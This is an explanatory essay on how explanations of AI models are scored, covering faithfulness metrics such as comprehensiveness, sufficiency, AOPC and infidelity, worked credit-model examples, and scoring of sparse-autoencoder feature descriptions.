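# Can the Quality of an AI Explanation Be Captured by a Single Number?

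## What is an explanation score, and what should it measure?

An explanation score is a single number that measures how good an explanation of an AI system is. Modern systems need explaining because they compute their outputs with millions or billions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those parameters. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many methods for producing explanations and many scores for grading them.

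An explanation score might grade an explanation of why a loan was refused. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit model that predicts default on a log-odds scale, where a higher number means a riskier applicant. For one applicant, a delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization (the applicant has drawn most of the available credit) add another 4, but only because they occur together.

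The lender could explain this refusal by giving each item a weight. A common method, the Shapley value, averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could enter the calculation. It splits the joint effect evenly, so delinquency gets 3, inquiries 2.5, and credit history and utilization 2 each. The lender could instead send a short list of the main reasons, as US law requires, naming delinquency and inquiries, the two largest items. If a language model had assessed the file, the lender could also pass on the paragraph the model wrote before deciding, which might describe missed payments and a burst of credit applications as signs of a household under strain.

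The weights add up exactly to the applicant's disadvantage of 9.5 points. The list is quicker to read, and the paragraph probably sounds best. Choosing the best explanation means deciding what an explanation should do, and anyone who designs an explanation score has to make that decision, whether or not they state it.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and a score built for one form often cannot grade another.

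- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output, like the four weights above. For an image the features are usually pixels, and the attribution appears as a heat map.
- A rationale selects some input features as important without weighting them. People often make one by keeping the top few entries of an attribution, as the lender did for the list.
- A simple stand-in model, or surrogate, imitates the original with something a person can follow, such as a small decision tree. It may imitate the whole model or only its behavior around one case.
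- A description of an internal feature is a short text about what makes some part of a network active, for example "mentions of missed payments". It concerns the model's workings in general, where the loan explanations concern one decision.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, also includes explanation by example. The best-known sort is the counterfactual, a version of the application changed just enough that the model would have approved it.

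### Qualities a score might target

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does; some authors call it fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for conflating the two, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible but false explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

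In a similar example from lending, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a known attack using German credit data. The attacker rigs a model to favor men, but makes a standard explanation method rank a harmless feature as the most important. An applicant who read the explanation would see nothing odd in it.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that one score cannot capture both plausibility and faithfulness. If the lender's letter stays the same but the model behind it is replaced with one that decides on different grounds, the letter is just as convincing but no longer describes the model. Its plausibility score should stay the same, while its faithfulness score should fall. This shows that the two scores can diverge, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do in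 practice.

Stability means that if the applicant's income changes by a dollar and the decision stays the same, the explanation should hardly change. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish this from giving the same explanation twice for the same input, which some methods fail to do because they draw random samples. Neither property ensures that an explanation is correct. If a lender printed "short credit history" on every refusal, its explanations would be perfectly stable and very simple, but most would be wrong.

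Simplifying an explanation can also remove information the applicant needs. Lenders often group related fields so that the applicant sees a few reasons instead of dozens. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large weight on the revolving-credit group does not show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Even when the arithmetic is exact, the applicant may not know which field to look at. A letter that listed every field in the file would be complete, but it would not help anyone.

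Usefulness depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Suppose the applicant's utilization figure is a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either item on the list, yet the list gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues consider this a flaw in the Shapley ranking when the purpose is to help people find mistakes. But they do not think it is enough to rank items by what happens when each one changes alone. If a model applies a penalty when either of two items is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either item.

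An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises concerns about the reverse case. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. An attribution that gives weight to age is then faithful to the model, but a doctor who concludes that age is linked to the disease is mistaken. Similarly, a loan applicant who follows the recommendation to increase their salary may change the model's output without becoming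 more likely to repay.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on its audience. A heat map over a text may help a developer find a bug but be hard to understand for a user with no training in machine learning. Usefulness is therefore the quality least suited to a score that ignores the audience.

### Why scores rely on stand-ins

Explanations are hard to grade for faithfulness because the model's true reasons are seldom available for comparison, and anyone who had them would not need the explanation. Inspecting an explanation also can't show whether it is faithful. If a heat map for a photograph of a bird highlights the background, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model ignores the bird. When people mark the words or pixels that ought to matter, they record what a person would have relied on, so a score that rewards agreement with those marks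 measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Researchers can sometimes build cases where they know the reasons for a model's output, by generating artificial data, using a model simple enough to read, or editing a model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to test the scores themselves. In one example, a model correctly denies that Rihanna is a researcher because it represents her as a singer. A sound score should rank an explanation that cites her singing, which is faithful, above one that cites her album sales, which is not. Such tests are valuable, but a score that passes them may still fail on a large model that nobody has edited.

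Even in simple cases such as linear models, the true explanation is disputed. Benchmarks often take the model's coefficients as the true explanation, but Rawal and colleagues object that this holds every applicant's explanation to the same standard, whatever is in their file.

For everything else, scores use something measurable in place of the true reasons. In the fullest survey of explanation scores, Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 and kept 362 publications that each introduced a score or a variant of one. They sorted the more than 400 scores in these publications into 41 groups by method. The most common method, with 119 references, compares explanations with known or human-annotated answers. The next most common, with 75, alters the features an explanation ranks as important and records how the output changes. Scores that measure an explanation's length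 or size have 51 references. Eight groups have only one reference each.

The reviewers sort the measures under seven qualities: faithfulness, plausibility, simplicity, the two kinds of stability, coverage (whether the method yields an explanation for every case) and efficiency. Faithfulness gets by far the most attention. Eighteen groups of measures target it directly, which suggests that researchers haven't found one they all accept. The reviewers found only two groups that had been used on explanations in natural language. The list omits usefulness to a particular user because the review covers only what a computer can calculate without asking anyone.

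### Whether the number measures what its name says

A score is valid if it measures what it is named for, and reliable if repeated measurements agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is reliable, but its systematic error makes it less valid.

Explanation scores are prone to systematic error because they are usually named after a quality but measure a proxy for it. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) examined eleven surveys of the field and found that researchers often introduce a score without stating which quality it is meant to measure. Papers also use the same name for different calculations, and different names for the same quality.

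*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a published faithfulness score, one component of which measures whether an explanation contains the answers to questions drawn from it. A language model reads the explanation and writes five questions based on it. The model under study then gets each question together with the explanation and reports whether the explanation contains the answer. The paragraph about the strained household would score well because it answers questions such as "What did the applicant's recent credit applications suggest?" It would score just as well if the model had never used the credit applications. The component may measure something worth knowing, but it does not measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

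*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) offers a way to look for such failures by breaking validity into seven parts, several of which apply easily to explanations. A valid faithfulness score should cover everything that faithfulness involves, agree with other measures of faithfulness, and predict observable outcomes, such as whether the decision changes when the lender corrects an item on the list.

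Rawal and colleagues ran this kind of check on their rigged credit models, which they knew decided by gender. They used a score that measures how far the output moves when the top-ranked feature changes. On one model, explanations that named the decoy averaged 0.148 and those that named gender averaged 0.032, so the wrong explanations scored higher. On another model, the correct explanations scored higher, so testing that model alone would not have revealed the problem.

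Part of the difficulty is that "faithfulness" can mean more than one thing. The lender's list could mean that the refusal depended on delinquency and inquiries, or that those two items would have been enough for a refusal. Both are claims about the model, and one can be true while the other is false. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but only its purpose can settle which claim has to be accurate. If they are right, two faithfulness scores that disagree may both be measuring something real, and the choice between them should depend on how the explanation will be used.

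### Why people want one number

The most practical reason for wanting a single number is that explanations conflict and someone has to choose between them. Rawal and colleagues ran four standard explanation methods on a single diabetes prediction. Body mass index counted toward the diagnosis in one explanation and against it in another. Their proposed score, which measures how well the top-ranked features alone recover the model's output, gave the four explanations 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Even if the score is debatable, it provides a way to rank conflicting explanations. They also note that shared benchmarks, such as ImageNet for image recognition, have driven much of the progress in AI. Explanation research has nothing comparable. Of roughly 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence and only one in seven included a user study.

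Automatic scores are also more practical than user studies. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behavior, reports that many researchers prefer them because user studies take time, money and organization, and because a developer can compute a score while still building the system. A team with ten thousand explanations to check has little choice but to use automatic scores. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting explanations, reports interviews with practitioners who said that their work often begins with the distribution of automatic scores. They also said that they compare several competing scores and find them hard to interpret.

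With a number, a company can also set a threshold. For example, it can refuse to release any model whose explanations average below 0.8, without arguing over each case. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that few scores come with a benchmark for what counts as good, so the cutoff tends to be whatever the company chooses.

Another reason is accountability. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that without standard measures it will be hard to ensure that AI systems comply with rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent. A developer who is free to choose the measure, or to tune its settings, can make a poor explanation look good. I think this is the best of the reasons, but it supports agreeing on measures in advance more than having only one. Seth and Sankarapu ask for a core set of metrics, adjusted for sectors such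 as healthcare and finance.

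## How are faithfulness scores for input features calculated, and why do they disagree?

For nearly all faithfulness scores for input features, the evaluator changes part of the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The scores differ in which parts the evaluator changes and which result counts as a success, so two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

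### The main formulas

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of these scores in a common notation. The model's input is x, such as a film review, and s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability that the review is positive. A higher s(x) means stronger support for that output. The output stays fixed throughout the test, so if deleting some words changes the prediction to "negative", s is still the probability of "positive".

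Two of the scores grade a rationale R, the set of features that an explanation names as important:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for the full review, 0.3 without the named words and 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6, which is good because the prediction depended heavily on the named words. Sufficiency is 0.1, which is also good because those words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full review. To score an attribution this way, the evaluator first turns it into a rationale by keeping the features with the highest weights. The number kept can affect the result, so DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced both scores in 2020, also averaged them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

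Deletion and insertion curves test the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on, recording s each time. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = average, over k = 0, 1, …, L, of s(x) − s(x without the top k features)

A high AOPC means that the output collapsed early. In the original version for photographs, the features are squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which the evaluator overwrites with random values. An insertion curve runs the other way. The evaluator starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels from the top of the ranking down:

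insertion score = average, over k, of s(blurred image with the top k features restored)

A high value means a few features were enough to restore the output. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so scoring three features 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gives the same result as scoring them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, in that order.

Infidelity uses the weights themselves. The evaluator subtracts an amount I₁ from the first feature, I₂ from the second and so on, and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

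infidelity = average, over perturbations I, of [(a₁I₁ + … + aₙIₙ) − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here a₁ to aₙ are the attribution's weights, and a low value is good. The formula does not specify the perturbations, which can be removals of single features, removals of groups of features, or random noise added to all features.

Faithfulness correlation also compares weights with changes, but ignores their scale:

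faithfulness correlation = correlation, over random feature sets S of one fixed size, between the total weight of S and s(x) − s(x without S)

Doubling every weight alters infidelity but leaves this correlation as it was. A close relative, the faithfulness estimate, removes one feature at a time.

### A worked example

A model with three features is enough to make these scores conflict. Let

s = 0.5 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

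where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed. The first two features might be the same late payment as reported by two credit bureaus. Either report triggers the full penalty of 0.5, and the other adds nothing. For the input (1, 1, 1), these are all the values the model can produce:

| Features kept | s |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0.5 |
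| x₃ alone | 0.4 |
| None | 0 |

For the rationale {x₁}, comprehensiveness is 0 because removing x₁ changes nothing while x₂ is still there. Sufficiency is 0.4 because keeping only x₁ lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. For {x₃}, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.5. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks {x₃} higher, while sufficiency, where lower is better, ranks {x₁} higher. Both scores are correct despite this rank reversal, because removing x₃ lowers the output more than removing x₁ does, while keeping only x₁ preserves more of the output than keeping only x₃.

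The curve-based scores conflict in the same way. Ranking the features x₃, x₁, x₂ gives a better AOPC than ranking them x₁, x₃, x₂ (0.425 against 0.325), but a worse insertion score (0.55 against 0.575).

A single score can also reverse its ranking of two explanations when its settings change. Shapley values, which split the joint penalty evenly, give three features attributions of (0.25, 0.25, 0.4). Feature ablation, which removes each feature separately and records the drop in the model's output, gives (0, 0, 0.4). If the evaluator measures infidelity by removing one feature at a time, the true drops are 0, 0 and 0.4. The ablation attributions match these drops exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are wrong by 0.25 on two of the three features, so their infidelity is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.042.

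Suppose the evaluator now removes two features at a time. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 0.5, and removing either pair that includes x₃ lowers it by 0.4. The Shapley weights predict drops of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65, and their infidelity is again 0.042. The ablation weights predict drops of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. They miss the joint effect of x₁ and x₂, so their infidelity rises to 0.083. The ranking of the two explanations has reversed, although the formula, the model and the explanations are the same.

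Faithfulness correlation also gives both attributions the same score at each setting, but that score changes even more between settings. Both attributions score 1, the best possible value, when features are removed one at a time, and −1, the worst, when they are removed in pairs. The pairwise score is so low because removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output most, yet that pair has the lowest total weight in both attributions. Such extreme values are easy to get with only three data points, but reporting either one without the setting would still badly mislead a reader.

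The scores disagree because x₁ and x₂ interact. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.5, and no set of additive weights can represent that. Every attribution of this model is therefore wrong about at least one removal, and the choice of perturbations determines which errors affect the score.

If the model were a plain sum of its features, much of the conflict would disappear. Removing R would lower the output by what R's features contribute, and keeping only R would lower it by what the other features contribute. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would therefore always add up to the same total, so the rationale that scored best on one would also score best on the other. An attribution that listed each feature's contribution would also have zero infidelity, whichever features the evaluator removed.

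Shanklin and colleagues prove a more general point with a four-feature model and three attributions, where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rate a different attribution best. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement does not depend on erratic model behavior.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Features can rarely be removed from real inputs as cleanly as the worked example assumes when it sets them to 0. A photograph with gray squares over it, a review with every fifth word missing, or a loan file with a twenty-year-old mortgage and no credit history may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The output might then change because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. A score based on removal treats both effects as evidence about the explanation.

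Evaluators also disagree about what should replace removed pixels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that researchers had used several replacements in color images, mostly without explaining why. Filling a pixel with the average color erases its content but may leave a visible flat patch. Filling it with a random color also breaks its relation to the pixels around it.

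One response is to look for the least disruptive replacement. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated explanations of models that read scanned documents. These models take in the words, their order, their positions on the page and an image of the page. For each kind of input, the researchers listed candidate replacements, overwrote a random 10, 25, 40 or 80% of the parts, and measured how much the model's performance fell. They then used the replacement that reduced performance the least. For one model, the chosen replacements were an average image for the page image and, for the words, the placeholder that marks a hidden word.

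Their reasoning is that every replacement removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from strangeness. This is sensible, but the test doesn't account for replacements that do little harm because they leave some of the information in place.

The problem affects tables of data as well as images. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, studied partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every row and the other features are left unchanged. If features are closely related, this creates many combinations that rarely occur. They generated data in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, and tried to rebuild four models' predictions by adding up the curves. The rebuilt predictions captured 89% and 91% of the variation for the two models made of decision trees,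 but only 54% and 62% for a neural network and a support vector machine, which are smooth functions.

The authors suggest that a tree's predictions stay within the range it learned, while a smooth model can produce extreme values for strange inputs. They did not test this directly. If they are right, removal-based scores are also hard to compare between models, because the same procedure disturbs some models' predictions more than others'.

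A more thorough remedy is to retrain the model, so that altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the evaluator computes an explanation for every training image and overwrites the highest-ranked pixels. The evaluator then trains a new model, with the same structure and starting values, on the altered images. If the explanations ranked the right pixels highest, the new model should be much less accurate than the original.

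But ROAR grades an explanation method across a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. It also takes a lot of computation, since every level of removal requires another round of training. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their tests for both reasons. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a new model rather than the original. Suppose the original used only the first bureau's report of a late payment. A model trained without that report can learn to use the second bureau's report and lose no accuracy. The explanation that named the first report would then look wrong, although it described the original model correctly.

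### How much do the scores disagree in practice?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners and tests give consistent results. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs with four methods. As a baseline they added an edge detector, which produces a similar-looking map but ignores the model. They graded the maps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with the faithfulness estimate. They calculated each score once with average colors replacing the removed pixels and once with random colors.

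The main check was whether a score ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are no more consistent than chance. They found that the scores can be statistically unreliable on individual maps, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. They also compared different scores on the same maps and concluded that the scores did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, reports that the method that came first on one score often came last on another. It recommends reporting several different scores along with their disagreements.

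That experiment used one small network, but others have found similar conflicts elsewhere. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Barr and colleagues, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, as evidence that an explanation can count as faithful on one score and unfaithful on another.

*DocXEval* reports more encouraging results from a much larger experiment. Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods to four models on eight datasets, and graded the results with 17 scores, ten of them for faithfulness or closely related qualities. Using rank correlations, they found that AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and the area between two deletion curves all correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-N, which is infidelity with random groups of features removed, correlated moderately with the others (around 0.5 to 0.65). Infidelity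 with random noise did not correlate with any of them, and neither did monotonicity, which is 1 if the output rises at every step as features return from least to most important, and 0 otherwise.

Some of the strong agreement comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. They obtained the area between the curves from the same deletion runs as AOPC, and they measured sufficiency by adding features back one group at a time, which makes it resemble an insertion curve. They also used the same replacements and divided the input into the same parts for all the removal-based scores. Agreement between such similar tests is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

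Saifullah and colleagues also averaged each score over a dataset before comparing rankings, while Tomsett and colleagues looked at single images. Both results can be true, because scores may agree that one method is better on average over a thousand documents and still disagree about the explanation of a particular document. *DocXEval* is therefore of some use to a developer choosing a method, but much less to a loan applicant with a single explanation.

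Even methods with good average scores can describe the same model differently. Three methods did best overall in *DocXEval*. Occlusion slides a window over the input and blanks out what it covers, raw attention reads importance from the model's internal attention weights, and integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input. Saifullah and colleagues used all three to explain how one model classified scanned documents, and measured what share of the top tenth of features in each explanation came from the page image. It was 83% with raw attention, 59% with occlusion and 18% with integrated gradients. Someone asking whether this model relies mainly on the text or the page image would get opposite answers from raw attention and integrated gradients.

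Faithfulness scores can also disagree because a score can resemble the method it grades. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared feature ablation, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from samples) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) across 32 datasets. Among the models with the best predictive performance, on cases that every model got right, the mean faithfulness estimate was 0.91 for ablation, 0.28 for Kernel SHAP and 0.25 for LIME.

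Ablation and the faithfulness estimate both remove one feature and record the change. The authors suggest that this similarity raises ablation's correlation, so its large lead may not mean it is the better method. The ablation weights in the worked example got a perfect infidelity score for the same reason. On selectivity, a deletion-curve score where lower is better, the three methods nearly tied at 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30.

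Selbæk and Hammer tried to avoid removing features. They argue that a correct account of what each feature does in a model should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's outputs. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the prediction. For a new case, they read the values off the curves and add them up, fitting only an overall level. The score is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that this sum reproduces on unseen data.

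They compared the new score with five established ones on 13 real datasets, using four kinds of model and 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. In each of the 1,040 combinations, they used each score to rank four explanation methods: partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects (a relative of partial dependence that avoids unlikely combinations of features). The average rank correlation with the new score was 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity. It was close to zero for the two scores that measure how concentrated the weights are and the one that measures stability, which is reasonable because those three are not supposed to measure faithfulness.

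How much the scores appear to agree also depends on how the researcher calculates agreement. When Selbæk and Hammer pooled all the results into one ranking, the correlation with infidelity fell from 0.43 to 0.12, while the correlation with the faithfulness correlation score rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The pooled ranking mixes explanations of different models and datasets, so the comparison within each combination of model and dataset is more relevant to someone choosing a method for one model. Within those combinations, even the scores intended to measure faithfulness agreed only moderately.

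Their results also suggest that interactions like the one in the worked example are common in real models. Even SHAP, the best of the four methods, reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the models' predictions. Badly estimated curves may explain part of the missing 20%, but some of it comes from interactions that no sum of separate effects could capture.

### Do the scores measure different things, or measure one thing badly?

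Shanklin and colleagues argue that each score results from three choices. The first is which altered inputs to compare with the original. The second is the test, meaning what the model must do for the comparison to count in the explanation's favor. The third is how to combine the results, usually as an average or a correlation.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both give an explanation a higher score when removing features causes a larger average drop in the model's output. They differ only in that comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while AOPC removes a growing series of sets. The prediction gap on important features instead adds noise to the top features and counts a change in either direction in the explanation's favor. If altering a feature raises the output, this improves the explanation's score on the prediction gap but lowers it on comprehensiveness.

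The eight scores fall into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the explanation's weights match the changes in the model's output when features are disturbed. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the prediction gap test whether disturbing the important features changes the output. Sufficiency, insertion and a version of the prediction gap for unimportant features test whether the important features are enough to produce the output, or whether the others can change without affecting it.

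Shanklin and colleagues think the eight scores disagree mostly because they define different quantities. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, and rival ideas of what faithfulness is can't explain most of the disagreement. Nor can errors in measuring a single agreed quantity, because the three-part analysis reproduces each score's rankings exactly.

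They also make an argument that does not depend on the formulas. The lender's list of reasons could be read as two different claims about the model, and an attribution can be read in even more ways. Its weights could be predictions of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking out the top few. Their example of how far an explanation's purpose can narrow the choice is the refusal notices that US lenders send.

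The analysis covers only attributions and rationales for a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains a new one. The authors also accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could be either part of the claim or a detail of measurement. Comparing an applicant with someone who was just approved makes a particular claim about why the lender refused, while choosing between gray and random pixels is more a detail of measurement.

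Other researchers think the disagreement comes mainly from unreliable scores, which could be replaced once better tests identify them. In 2023 Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus, a procedure for finding out which explanation scores are reliable. AttributionLab, from the same year, uses networks with weights set by hand, so the researchers know which features each network uses. Selbæk and Hammer cite a study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several common scores gave wrong results even on transparent models with known answers.

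There is good evidence that some scores are faulty. In *DocXEval*, monotonicity was 0 most of the time, because a little noise at any step is enough to break a rising sequence. Noise-based infidelity was nearly identical for almost every method, and a score that barely varies cannot rank explanations. Infidelity did better in the same study when the perturbations removed groups of features, but the researchers also calculated it on grouped features instead of raw ones, so the change in perturbation may not explain the whole improvement.

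Selbæk and Hammer ran a more direct test by deliberately damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to each explanation's curves, measured in multiples of the curve's spread. For the most severe damage, they shuffled each curve's values, so a curve that showed risk rising steadily with debt would keep the same values but attach them to the wrong levels of debt. They then recorded how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

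| Score | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the predictions (new score) | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity (stability) | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

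Infidelity, which used small random noise in this experiment, usually ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one. The researchers think this is because the noise test mostly measures the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity, which reward concentrated weights, tended to rate damaged explanations higher at every level. The test may favor some scores, because three of them use weights derived from the curves that the researchers damaged. But a shuffled explanation is not more faithful than an intact one under any sensible definition, so infidelity's ranking here is an error and not a different interpretation of faithfulness.

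The disagreement in the worked example is harder to attribute to measurement error. The formula is known, every calculation is exact, and unfamiliar inputs are not a problem because the formula defines an output for every combination of the three features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency still rank the rationales in opposite orders, so better measurement could not make them agree.

The same difficulty arises in tests with known answers. A researcher who builds this model by hand knows that either x₁ or x₂ alone triggers the penalty, but must still decide whether the correct weights are 0.25 each, because they share the penalty, or 0 each, because removing either one changes nothing. These tests work best when every reasonable claim gives the same ranking, such as an intact explanation above a scrambled one. They can show that a score is bad, but they cannot be used to choose between two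 good scores that test different claims.

Selbæk and Hammer's own results fit this pattern. Faithfulness correlation and their new score detected damage about equally well, averaging 0.98 and 0.97 with no statistically significant difference, but the two scores were not interchangeable. Their rankings of the four intact methods had an average correlation of only 0.45. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since partial dependence and accumulated local effects were nearly tied on the new score.

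Both accounts are therefore partly right. If two scores test the same claim but disagree, for instance because one fills gaps with gray pixels and the other with random ones, the evaluator should look for a measurement problem. If they test different claims, the developer has to say which claim the explanation makes rather than hide that decision by averaging the scores. For example, an applicant who wants to know whether correcting one entry would change the result needs a test that alters only that entry, while one who wants to know whether the listed reasons were enough for a refusal needs a test that keeps only those reasons.

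## What do scores for descriptions of a network's internal features show?

Scores for descriptions of internal features, such as "mentions of missed payments", usually measure how well a reader could predict from the description alone when the feature is active. A description can score well even if the feature has no effect on the network's output.

### From a feature to a score

Single neurons are hard to describe because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity in one layer of a language model. It represents that activity with a few active features out of many thousands, then rebuilds the original activity from them. These features are usually easier to describe than neurons, but there can be millions of them, far too many for people to label.

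Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the labeling in three steps:

1. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 passages that activated it, with the active tokens marked. That model wrote a short description.
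3. They gave the description and a different set of passages to a language model acting as a judge, which used the description to predict the feature's activity. The score measures how good the predictions were.

The last step has several versions. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token:

simulation score = correlation, over all tokens, between predicted and actual activity

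A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation. Like faithfulness correlation, the score ignores scale. Because a feature is rarely active, evaluators usually mix random passages with those that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that with only 640 tokens per feature, a random sample would probably contain no strong activity for most features.

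In detection scoring, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The basic formula, as given in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), is a plain accuracy:

detection score = correct predictions ÷ passages tested

In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Suppose a feature responds to the word "payment", but only in complaints about late fees. The description "the word payment" might do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, and worse on detection, because it also matches passages that mention payment in other contexts.

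Detection and fuzzing are popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

### Easy and hard test passages

A detection score depends heavily on the passages in which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a text reports a missed payment. A vague description of it is "text about personal finance", and a precise one is "mentions of missed payments". The judge sees ten active passages and ten inactive ones. In an easy test, the inactive passages are recipes and football reports, while in a hard test they are about savings accounts, mortgage rates and loans repaid on time.

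| Description | Active passages right | Easy inactive passages right | Easy score | Hard inactive passages right | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Precise | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 9 of 10 | 95% |

The precise description gets only one passage wrong, about a borrower who "has never missed a payment". The easy test does not distinguish the two descriptions. On the hard test, the vague description does no better than a judge who always answers yes.

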